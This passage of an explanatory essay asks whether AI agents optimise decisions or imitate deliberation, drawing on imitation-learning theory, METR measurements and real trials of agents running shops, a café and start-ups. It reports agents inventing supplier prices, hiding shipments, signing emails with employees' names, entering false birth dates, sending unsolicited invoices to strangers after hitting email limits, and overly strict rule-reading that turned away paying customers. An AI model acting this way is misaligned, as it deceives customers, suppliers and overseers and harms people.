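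Smolin and Wilder also varied the payoffs, as the can-ordering test does. If missing a case of kidney disease is twice as bad as an unnecessary test, a model should test everyone whose chance of having it is above 33%. If a missed case is 19 times as bad, the threshold falls to 5%. Of the three models whose thresholds they compare in detail, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the correct ones. It also responded in much the same way when the problem was presented as a probability threshold, a set of costs or a bet. Weaker models often bet only at a higher probability.

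This is good evidence that a recent model can act on its beliefs when someone states the payoffs and asks for one decision. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* similarly found that models accept and refuse contracts sensibly given their own forecasts. Neither study tested decisions that build on one another over weeks, which is where the importer's agents went wrong.

### Bad reasoning and bad values

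An agent may also choose badly because it has the wrong objective. Qian and He (2026) try to separate this from poor reasoning in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*. They define a model's rational value risk as the average value of a perfectly rational reasoner's answers minus the average value of the model's own answers, judging both by the same standard.

In mathematics and programming, a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and the rational reasoner is assumed to be always right, so the measure is just the error rate. Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.042 on school-level problems and 0.885 on recent competition problems. GPT-5.5 scored 0.431 on the competition problems, which is surprisingly high for a model of its generation and may reflect the test settings. An error rate doesn't distinguish a model that reasons badly from one that never learned the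 necessary mathematics, so the measure doesn't isolate irrationality, despite its name.

Conversation has no correct answers to compare against, so Qian and He used DeepSeek-V4-Pro as a stand-in for the rational reasoner. In one version of the test, a smaller DeepSeek model judged the answers. In another, each model judged its own answers, and Qwen2.5-72B scored very slightly better than the supposedly rational standard on one benchmark.

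Llama 3.1 8B's error rate on a standard mathematics test fell from 45% to 21% when its answer to each problem was chosen by majority vote from 32 attempts instead of two. A model that gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one has the necessary knowledge but doesn't use it reliably in a single attempt. Voting helped much less on competition problems, which the small models tested probably couldn't solve at all.

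### Telling the three failures apart

Suppose the shop's agent orders 60 cans in a week when high demand has a 20% chance. It may wrongly think the chance is 50%. It may know the odds but care more about never running out than about profit. Or it may know the odds, want the profit and order 60 anyway. An experimenter can find out which by making two changes, one at a time.

| Change | If the agent lacks knowledge | If its preferences are unsuitable | If it fails to turn them into action |
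|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the agent the true odds | It orders 20 | It still orders 60 | It still orders 60 |
| Let a program pick the best order from the agent's own odds and preferences | The program orders 60 | The program orders 60 | The program orders 20 |

The program needs a good account of what the agent believes and wants. Several differently worded questions give a better estimate of a belief than one does, at least for weaker models. Preferences are harder to establish, because an agent may describe them wrongly. The experimenter should infer them from some of the agent's choices and check that they predict its other choices much better than the value model did in the grid world. An agent can also have more than one of these faults, and then neither change alone will correct the order.

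Gemma 2's failure with the buttons is the clearest case of an agent not acting on what it knew. A program that pressed whichever button the model had scored highest would have been right 87% of the time. The importer's agents are harder to classify. DeepSeek-V4-Pro may have expected the canal to stay closed for months, or it may have given empty shelves more weight than the stated $20 a unit. Telling it that the closure would last two weeks would test the first explanation. If it still bought too much, a program could calculate the cheapest order from the model's forecast and the stated costs, then repeat the calculation with a higher penalty for empty shelves. If no plausible penalty made the purchases worthwhile, neither the model's forecast nor its preferences could explain them.

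## When imitation is enough

An agent that only imitates could still run a shop well if the shopkeepers it copies run theirs well and its circumstances stay close to theirs. Copying tends to give good results under these conditions:

- The situation is familiar. Thousands of shopkeepers have written about slow Februaries and late deliveries, so an agent has plenty to copy when it meets one.
- The task is short, or mistakes are recoverable. An order for 60 cans that the supplier hasn't shipped can still become an order for 20.
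- Feedback comes soon. An agent that sees a payment fail can send it again, but if it finds out a month later it may already have lost the supplier.
- Something can check the result, as Lean did for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.
- The expert acts on information that the imitator also has. A shopkeeper might order 60 cans because a customer mentioned a school sports day. An agent that sees the orders but never hears such tips can't learn when to order 60.

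An agent doesn't always need all five conditions. A task of two or three steps may succeed even if no step can be undone, and a strict checker can make up for a lot of bad guesses. Missing information is harder to make up for, because more examples of the same kind won't provide it.

### How one mistake leads to another

The simplest kind of imitation learning, behaviour cloning, trains a model to predict what an expert did in each situation the expert faced. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) analyses what happens when such a model acts on its predictions, since its actions change the situations it meets next. Suppose the shop's agent misreads an invoice and underpays its supplier, who stops delivering. The successful shopkeepers it learned from never let that happen, so the agent has no example to follow. It is now more likely to make a second mistake,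 which would take it even further from the situations it was trained on.

Let *H* be the number of steps in the task, and let ε be the chance of a wrong action at each step while the imitator is still in the kind of situation the expert would be in. Suppose each wrong step costs one unit, and every step after the first mistake also goes wrong. As *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains, the first mistake comes at step *t* with probability ε(1 − ε)^(*t* − 1) and costs *H* − *t* + 1 units. That probability is at most ε, the cost is at most *H*, and the first mistake could come at any of *H* steps, so the expected cost is at most ε*H*². It also can't exceed *H*, since each of the *H* steps costs at most one unit.

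An imitator that recovers immediately loses only one unit per mistake, for a total of about ε*H*. If it takes up to five steps to recover, the total loss is at most 5ε*H*, which still grows in proportion to the task's length. The table compares these cases for an error rate of 0.001.

| Steps in the task | Expected loss if each mistake costs one step | Expected loss if the first mistake ruins the rest | Worst-case bound, ε*H*² |
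|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

An imitator that can't recover does not do noticeably worse than one that can over 10 steps, but over 1,000 steps it loses more than a third of the task. The bound also stops being informative at 1,000 steps, because it gives a loss of 1,000, the worst possible result. At 2,000 steps it gives a loss of 4,000, twice the number of steps in the task. In general, the bound becomes uninformative once *H* reaches 1/ε.

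According to Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Ross and Bagnell showed that losses can grow as fast as the bound allows, even in an environment with only three states.

Even in a forgiving environment, an imitator can recover from a mistake only if it knows what to do next. An expert's records seldom show this, because the expert seldom makes the mistake. A later method called DAgger lets the imitator act and asks the expert what they would have done in each situation it reaches. A shop's owner could do the same by going through the agent's week and noting what she would have ordered each day, including the days after the supplier stopped delivering. With DAgger, the loss grows in proportion to μ*H*, where μ is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over afterwards. If a single wrong action can ruin everything, μ may be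 as large as *H*, and the growth is quadratic again.

### When the bound is too gloomy, and when it isn't gloomy enough

Foster and colleagues show that behaviour cloning can do much better than the old bound suggests, even when the imitator can't query an expert. They train the imitator with the logarithmic loss, the same kind of loss used to pretrain language models. The loss is larger the less probability the imitator gave to the expert's action, and infinite if it gave that action zero probability.

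Suppose training selects one of 1,000 policies, each of which always acts the same way in the same situation, and one of them is the expert's. Only policies that match all 1,000 recorded runs from beginning to end remain candidates. A policy that departs from the expert somewhere in more than 1% of runs has less than a 0.005% chance of matching them all. Across all 1,000 policies, the chance that any such policy remains is below 5%. So with more than 95% probability, the selected policy departs from the expert in at most 1% of runs and loses at most 1% of the total payoff, whether a run lasts 10 steps or 1,000. If longer runs offer proportionally more payoff, the maximum loss grows linearly with run length.

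The old bound must cover policies whose mistakes are spread so thinly that a large share of long runs contains one. Training would have rejected such a policy because it would have contradicted some of the records.

The result assumes that the expert's policy is among the candidates, that the imitator uses one policy throughout rather than learning a separate one for each step, and that the expert acts predictably. If the expert sometimes acts at random, quadratic growth can return unless mistakes are recoverable. The assumption of predictability fits language models poorly, because a model learns from millions of people who would do different things in the same situation. Still, when Foster and colleagues trained imitators of a simulated walking robot and an Atari player, the loss didn't increase with the length of the run. In simplified text-generation experiments, the loss was also largely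 independent of length.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, reach a much harsher conclusion about systems such as robots, whose positions and movements vary continuously. They prove that imitation can fail even under conditions that ought to make it safe, when the effects of a small disturbance die away exponentially fast and the expert responds smoothly and predictably. In some of these systems, the errors of any smooth and predictable imitator that uses only the current state will exceed its errors on the expert's records by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. If an error grew by 10% at each step, for example, it would be nearly 14,000 times its original size after 100 steps.

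The theorem holds for every method that learns only from the expert's data, including reinforcement learning from recorded rewards. An imitator can avoid its result by reacting abruptly to small changes, by using earlier states as well as the current one, by adding randomness that varies strongly with the state, or by learning from expert records that cover a wide enough range of situations. The theorem is relevant to people who build robot arms, but it has little bearing on a language-model agent that orders cans, because the agent chooses among discrete tokens, usually by random sampling, and can use its history.

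### An expert who knows where the prize is

A model that predicts an expert perfectly can still make bad decisions if the expert knew something the model doesn't. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. A model learns from records that include the expert's choices and their results, but not what the expert knew.

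As a spectator, the model makes no mistakes. Before the expert chooses, it gives each box a 50% chance of holding the prize. If the expert opens box 1, the model infers that the prize is there:

P(prize in 1 | box 1 chosen) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

When the model itself has to choose, it picks box 1 at random, applies the same calculation to its own choice and predicts with certainty that it will find the prize. Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion. The calculation is valid only if the choice depended on where the prize was.

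Their remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, written do(*a*), which carry no information about what came before them. The model would have picked box 1 with probability ½ wherever the prize was, so its choice leaves the odds where they were:

P(prize in 1 | do(box 1 chosen)) = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = ½

In this example, one look inside the box shows whether it holds the prize. The delusion can last much longer if the evidence is noisy. Suppose the prize box stays the same for many rounds. The prize box pays out in 60% of rounds and the other box in 40%, and the expert picks the prize box 90% of the time. The model picks box 1 and wins nothing. If box 1 is the prize box, an expert is nine times as likely to pick it as if it isn't, but winning nothing is only two-thirds as likely. A model that counts its own choice as evidence multiplies these two ratios, so it moves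 from even odds to 6 to 1 that box 1 is the prize box, even though it won nothing.

| Times the model has chosen box 1 and won nothing | Probability it gives box 1, counting its own choices | Probability it gives box 1, counting only the results |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 86% | 40% |
| 5 | 99.99% | 12% |

If the model goes on choosing as it thinks the expert would, it has a 90% probability of picking box 1 again after five losses. If it counts only the results as evidence, the probability is 19%. This correction lets the imitator adapt, and Ortega and colleagues note that under broad conditions such a policy will come to match the expert's.

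The problem disappears if the imitator can see what the expert saw, or can infer it from its own observations. The correction also requires knowing what causes what. If someone always waited to hear the model's choice and then put the prize in the box it had named, the choice would be evidence of where the prize is.

Language-model agents can mistake their own guesses for evidence because the scaffold puts their words back into the prompt alongside everything else. A shop's agent might order 60 cans on a guess, see the order in its history the following week and continue as a shopkeeper with a reliable tip would. The smallest Gemma model's habit of pressing whichever button appeared most often in its history looks a bit like the same mistake, although plain repetition would explain it just as well. Ortega and colleagues show that training can teach a model to treat its own actions differently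 from observations, if the error signals for the two differ. Rewarding results should also help teach this distinction, because an agent that trusts its own guesses will lose reward whenever they are wrong.

### How long are the tasks that agents can finish?

The best measurements of agents on long tasks come from software work, and most are by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes on tasks that a model completes half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks, runs each model six times on every task, and fits a curve that predicts the model's success from the human time. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.

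The time horizon measures task difficulty, so it differs from the *H* in the compounding-error bound. Agents often need fewer actions than people, because they can write in one go a program that a person would build by trial and error. So a task that takes a person twelve hours may require far fewer decisions from an agent.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a time horizon of about 4 minutes. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, reached 40 minutes at the end of 2024, GPT-5 about three hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 about 12 hours in February 2026. By then METR was running out of tasks hard enough to test the newest models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview,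 it warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

METR's latest results appeared on November 20, 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which used longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

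The trend is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks hardly get harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

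### Why long software tasks succeed

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps and has a 1% chance of making a serious mistake at each. If it can't correct any mistakes, its chance of finishing without one is about 1 in 23,000. If tests reveal 95% of its mistakes and it can always undo those and try again, its chance of finishing with no uncorrected mistakes is about 60%. Programmers already work this way, since they can run a program within seconds of changing it and restore the earlier version if the change made things worse.

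METR's tasks meet nearly all the conditions for successful imitation. They are self-contained, with clear success criteria that a program can check. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes the original paper's list of ways they differ from real work: no task involves other agents, few require the economical use of a limited resource, and very few punish mistakes. The human testers generally receive the same instructions as the agents, so they have no extra information about the task.

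Random slips that build up over time can't be the main reason for failure, though. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If accumulated slips caused most of the failures, tasks of the same length would have similar success rates. Whether GPT-5 has the skills for a particular task seems to matter more than the number of steps.

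*AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reports that developers of all major general-purpose models now use reinforcement learning to improve reasoning, and that progress has been greatest where answers are easy to verify. Training on results also addresses the weakness that Ross and Bagnell identified. An agent that practises on its own attempts will break a program, see a test fail and have to repair the damage. It therefore learns in the situations its own mistakes create, much as an imitator does under DAgger, but with test results in place of the expert's advice.

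Success on long software tasks doesn't show that imitation alone was enough, because the agents that succeed have also learned from results and can test and undo their work as they go. The history of the time horizon doesn't separate these causes. The tenfold increase from GPT-4 to o1 may reflect training a model to reason, but other things also changed in those 21 months, and most of the increase falls in the range where Fithian found that tasks barely get harder.

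A better experiment would compare the same model before and after outcome training, which is possible with Olmo 3. Both versions would attempt the same long tasks, with and without the ability to run tests. If the earlier version succeeded without tests, imitation would have been enough for those tasks, though the policy it had learned might still be optimising. If the earlier version succeeded only with tests, part of the selection would be happening outside the model. If only the later version succeeded, with or without tests, outcome training would have taught it something the examples hadn't.

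### Work that doesn't meet the conditions

Agents do worse when these conditions hold less well. METR found that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of scoring it with a program. In its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. None met the institute's standard for an employee, including the two in the title, which lead its index of general capability.

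The same gap appears inside AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses company data to estimate the length of real internal tasks that agents complete 80% of the time. After an adjustment for impossible requests and broken tools, the estimates are about nine minutes of human work at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's tasks are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Some of the difference arises because METR times people who are new to each task, and an experienced employee might finish up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold adjustment would leave a gap of three or four times.

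OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October, agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but 35% of those that involved launching one. This gap fits the conditions fairly well, since someone who monitors a run gets constant feedback, while a badly launched run can waste a lot of computing time. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

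Other figures fit less well. Agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, which no program can easily check, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that run OpenAI's models, even though engineers can test that code. One possible explanation is that this code has to fit a large body of internal software, and the engineers who maintain that software know things about it that nobody wrote down. Byrnes predicted this kind of trouble with a company's private software. But the success rate for two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October, so if missing knowledge is holding agents back, either they or the people who brief them are finding ways to supply it.

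## What happened when agents were given businesses to run

Running a business meets few of the conditions under which copying works well. A bad price may take weeks to show in the accounts, the owner can't easily undo an order once it has arrived, and no program can check whether a shop was right to sell candles. Since 2025, two small companies, Andon Labs and Bottleneck Labs, have given agents real money to run businesses.

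### Project Vend

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, searched the web for suppliers, kept notes and answered customers on Slack. Andon Labs staff restocked the shop and, without telling Claudius, posed as its wholesaler.

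Claudius found suppliers quickly and refused orders for harmful goods, but it lost money. Anthropic reports that a customer offered it $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. When tungsten cubes became popular with staff, it quoted prices without looking up the cost and sold cubes for less than it had paid. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge that had the same drink for free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. For a time it also told customers to send payments to an account it had invented.

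One employee asked why Claudius gave Anthropic staff 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced it would end discount codes, but was offering them again within days. This looks like the knowing-doing gap, unless the decision was no longer in its prompt.

On March 31, Claudius reported a conversation about restocking with someone at Andon Labs who didn't exist. The next morning it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It then noticed that it was April Fool's Day and wrote notes about a meeting that never took place, in which Anthropic's security staff explained the episode as a joke. After that it went back to normal. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode or how Claudius recovered.

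Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that none of the other agents the company was running at the time had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly intervened.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius now had customer records, a web browser, reminders, and an inventory list that always showed what each item had cost. It could also send payment links, so customers paid before it ordered. Anthropic prompted it to research a product's price and delivery time before quoting either, and counts this procedure among the most effective changes. Quoted prices and delivery times increased but became more realistic. The business largely stopped having loss-making weeks, and it expanded to New York and London.

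A manager, Seymour Cash, helped much less. Cash was another agent running on the same model as Claudius, and Claudius needed its approval for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled, store credits doubled, and Cash approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. The two agents sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic suspects that the shop may have made money in spite of Cash. Srinivasan and colleagues similarly found that reviewers did little for software teams running on the same model. A third agent, which made only custom clothing and other branded goods, was more useful.

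Customers could still easily talk the agents into bad decisions. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until an employee told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated a vending machine agent into giving away its entire stock.

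The second phase clearly went better, but it is hard to say why, because Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the prompts over the same months that its employees grew tired of asking for discounts.

### A simulated year

Andon Labs also tests models under similar conditions in a simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*. It gives each agent $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco, and scores it only on its bank balance after one simulated year. The agent finds suppliers on the internet, negotiates by email, moves stock from storage to the machine and pays a fee of $2 a day. The run ends if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Sales depend on price, weather, season and the day of the week. Some suppliers try to cheat, deliveries arrive late, and unhappy customers demand refunds. One run takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages.

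The table shows the leading results on September 24, 2026, from the public leaderboard and from three models that Andon Labs had just tested. Each balance is an average over five or six runs. The last column compares the balances with about $63,000, Andon Labs' estimate, cited by Epoch AI, of what a strong human strategy could earn.

| Model | Final balance | Share of the human estimate |
|---|---|---|
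| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | 17% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 15% |

The estimate was calculated rather than measured from a person running the machine. It assumes an operator who finds the most lucrative products, bargains hard and keeps the best possible stock (dvmblog, 2026). Few shopkeepers would manage all of that, so the estimate is closer to an upper target than to ordinary human performance. It still gives a rough measure of regret, which isn't available for real shops.

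The best models use their tools at a steady rate all year and buy at good prices, which some of them get by lying. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's prompt or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. Claude Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had agreed with one distributor by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the distributor had charged those lower amounts. Grok 4.7's notes included a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. But GPT-6 Astra never lied and earned the most, so dishonesty isn't necessary for a high score.

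### A shop and a café

In 2026, Andon Labs moved on to businesses with premises and staff. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease in San Francisco at $7,500 a month, then gave Luna, an agent that runs on Claude, $100,000 and a credit card. Luna had to open a shop and make a profit. It chose the stock, posted job advertisements and interviewed about 20 people by video call with its camera off. Andon Market opened on April 1 and sells candles, books, snacks and games. Fortune (2026) notes that Andon Labs, not Luna, formally employs the workers and guarantees their pay.

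Luna reasoned about the business fluently. On its thirteenth day, it wrote in an essay, *On Running a Real Business*, that curiosity about an AI shopkeeper brings customers in once and that quality has to bring them back. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna also predicted a profit within three months, which its founders thought unlikely. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that the shop was down $62,000 after four months. Four months' rent comes to $30,000, so a good human manager might also have lost money.

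Luna's management of people is easier to fault. Employees arrived late 27 times, and each time Luna answered with some version of "no worries". It approved every request for time off, including some that left nobody to open the shop. One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had written an attendance policy and then forgotten it. Andon Labs eventually told it to search its memory for policies and consider whether the worker was a good fit. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Boss Fires Employee for Being Late 17 Out of 23 Shifts*, Luna at first recommended only a formal warning. It advised dismissal after Andon Labs asked it to think harder, and people at the company then dismissed the worker.

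Luna remained lenient after moving to a newer model. In July, when Luna was running on Claude Fable 5, an employee warned that they would be half an hour late and then opened the shop 91 minutes late. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), Luna recorded this as "no issue".

Luna also gave false accounts of its work. Forbes BiH's *Tri godine i budžet od 100.000 dolara* reports that Luna told NBC News it had ordered products that the shop didn't have. Luna later admitted that it struggles not to invent plausible details under the pressure of an interview.

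The Stockholm café opened in mid-April under Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reports that the café had sold about $5,700 worth of food and drink by early May. Futurism puts its starting budget at $21,000 and its spending at more than $16,000, some of which must have gone on opening costs. Mona ordered thousands of rubber gloves for a handful of staff. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs on Mona's other purchases, which included 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the baristas objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. To avoid spoilage, Mona bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for the sandwiches instead of fresh ones.

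Some of Mona's odd decisions had better reasons. Vedomosti's *ИИ научился увольнять* (2026) reports that Mona passed over the cheapest electricity supplier and signed a three-year contract with one that didn't ask for BankID, a Swedish digital identity that an agent can't have. Mona was less honest with the alcohol licensing office, signing its emails with an employee's name because it expected officials to answer a person faster. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* says that after Andon Labs told Mona to stop, it did it again under another colleague's name.

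### Invoices, spam and sleep

Bottleneck Labs gave its agents less guidance and much less time. The company itself wrote the accounts of these runs. In the first, *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, an agent called Saul took over GutCheck, a working iPhone app with 61 users. Saul had $350 and full control of a computer, and was told to grow the business as much as possible in 24 hours.

Saul began sensibly by reviewing the app's cash, users and code. It then spent most of the day looking for somewhere to advertise, but bot detectors and login errors blocked it nearly everywhere. As the deadline approached, it set up a $99.50 campaign on a site that supplies app testers and encouraged them to buy the product. It emailed existing users repeatedly and changed the price six times, ending at zero. The app gained five users and no revenue. The company's headline gives a loss of $447, but Saul's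 cash fell by only $99.50, the price of the tester campaign.

In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave seven models $300 and a computer each for up to 72 hours and told them to make as much money as they could. Together the agents sent 2,797 emails, and their only income was $5 that Grok 4.5 paid itself. They spent about $360, and their computing cost the company around $2,800. The company has published the full traces.

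Qwen 3.8 built a service that checks public software projects for faults. It emailed free reports to the projects' owners until its email provider limited it, then bought an account with another provider, which blocked it. It then turned to Stripe, a payment company that emails every invoice to the customer, and sent 50 strangers invoices totalling $12,350 for work they hadn't ordered. Its reasoning trace included the question of whether this was too aggressive and the conclusion that it was a legitimate way to sell. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 addresses of job seekers from a public forum, sent them offers to rewrite their CVs, and switched to Stripe invoices when it reached its email limit. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and cancelled the invoices.

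Almost every agent chose to sleep for more than half of the run, and one, Muse, slept for over 40 hours without a break.

### Fifteen businesses and twelve sales

On December 5, 2026, Andon Labs published MMM-Bench ("Make Me a Million"), a similar trial of the newest and most capable models. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the design. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each devised and started five businesses, with $1,000 for each business and no human help. Every business had a bank account, a debit card, card payments, a website, a browser and email, and its agent could create other agents to help. The rules banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours. Each business also had to sell something that a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot. The businesses launched on November 30 and ran for 77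 hours.

All fifteen businesses lost money. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists each one's result, and the table combines those figures with the revenue Faisal reports.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Total loss | Average loss | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $447 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $1,013 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
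| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $1,282 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

Fable earned nearly all its revenue from two businesses. Reports that builders need for energy permits brought in $316, and same-day printing of funeral programmes brought in $338. The funeral business also made the largest loss of the fifteen businesses, because its costs came to about $840. Neon was the most independent of the three agents and finished tasks that the others referred to a person. But it twice entered false birth dates on sign-up forms, which Fable refused to do, and it promised customers things it didn't yet have.

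Astra spent $65 per business on advertising. It refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, and it asked for human help 21 times in a trial that offered none. It read the 24-hour rule so strictly that it turned away people who were ready to pay. Faisal gives the example of a Santa actor who was available in time.

An agent that spent nothing would have lost nothing and beaten all fifteen businesses, so the ranking can't separate good judgement from pessimism. An agent that works out that its advertisements won't pay for themselves will spend little and rank high, but so will one that expects everything to fail. If Andon Labs offered both agents a product for which every dollar of advertising brought in two, only the first would start spending. This is the same kind of test as the can-ordering one, and MMM-Bench doesn't include it.

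Faisal quotes Andon Labs as saying that Astra won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". The small advertising budget fits this explanation quite well, since a cautious owner might run a cheap trial and stop when nobody bought. The refusals of customers don't fit it, because Astra had already paid for the advertisements by the time those customers appeared, and an agent maximising profit would have taken any order that earned more than it cost to fill. The refusals look more like attempts to avoid breaking a rule than like the result of a demand forecast.

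Judging by Fable's figures, doing very little seems to have been close to the best choice in those three days, whatever Astra's reasons. Fable's costs (its losses plus its revenue) come to about $1,711, so it took in roughly 41 cents for each dollar it spent. It turned 1.7% of clicks on its advertisements into sales, whereas businesses run by people typically convert about 4%. At 4%, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,640, and Fable would still have made a small loss even if the extra orders had cost nothing to fill. A higher conversion rate would have removed most of the loss, but a profit also required cheaper advertising, higher-priced products or more time.

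### Why the businesses failed

An agent can make a bad decision because of missing memory, a badly set goal or missing optimisation. When memory is missing, the agent lacks a fact it once had because the scaffold no longer puts it in the prompt. When the goal is badly set, the agent's choices respond to consequences, but its instructions or training have given it an aim its owner doesn't share. When optimisation is missing, the agent has the facts and the right goal, but its choice still doesn't depend on the consequences. Only missing optimisation supports the view that agents merely imitate deliberation.

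Luna forgot its attendance policy, and IBTimes UK reports that Andon Labs regards poor memory as one of the biggest causes of Luna's mistakes. But even after looking for the policy, Luna recommended only a warning. Andon Labs could test whether forgetting was the main problem by putting the policy and each worker's record at the top of every prompt. If Luna then acted after the third or fourth late arrival, forgetting was the main problem. If it still wrote "no worries", better memory would not be enough to make it enforce the policy. The test is practical because Andon Labs has already replayed the dismissal on seven models.

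Agents that lose money to please customers are probably pursuing a badly set goal. Anthropic suspects that training to be helpful made its agents decide like "a friend who just wants to be nice". A simple reflex to agree would look much the same, but it would count as a lack of optimisation. In the second phase of Project Vend, refunds and store credits rose when the manager cut discounts, as one would expect if the agents wanted satisfied customers and found another way to please them. This is weak evidence of a goal, because a growing shop has more sales to refund. A better test would vary the consequences of generosity. In some weeks, the experimenter could tell Claudius that one more discount would close the shop and leave customers with nowhere to buy their drinks. An agent that values happy customers should refuse the discount in those weeks, while an agent with a reflex to agree would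 still grant it.

Claudius lost money on tungsten cubes partly because it simply didn't look up what they cost. Its pricing improved when the scaffold displayed the cost and made Claudius check it.

The agents' false claims have at least two causes. Claudius's invented payment account could only lose it money, and Luna gained nothing by telling a reporter about goods it had never ordered. An agent that writes what a shopkeeper would typically say, without checking whether it is true, would make such mistakes. A lack of optimisation best explains them, although missing memory may contribute, because an agent that can't find the real account number has to write something. Giving Claudius a tool that looks up the number would show how much memory matters. Opus 5.5's false prices are different, because it calculated them to win a discount, and a supplier matched one. If Andon Labs told the agent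 that suppliers share information and charge liars more, an optimiser would stop inventing prices, but an agent that only imitates hard bargaining would continue.
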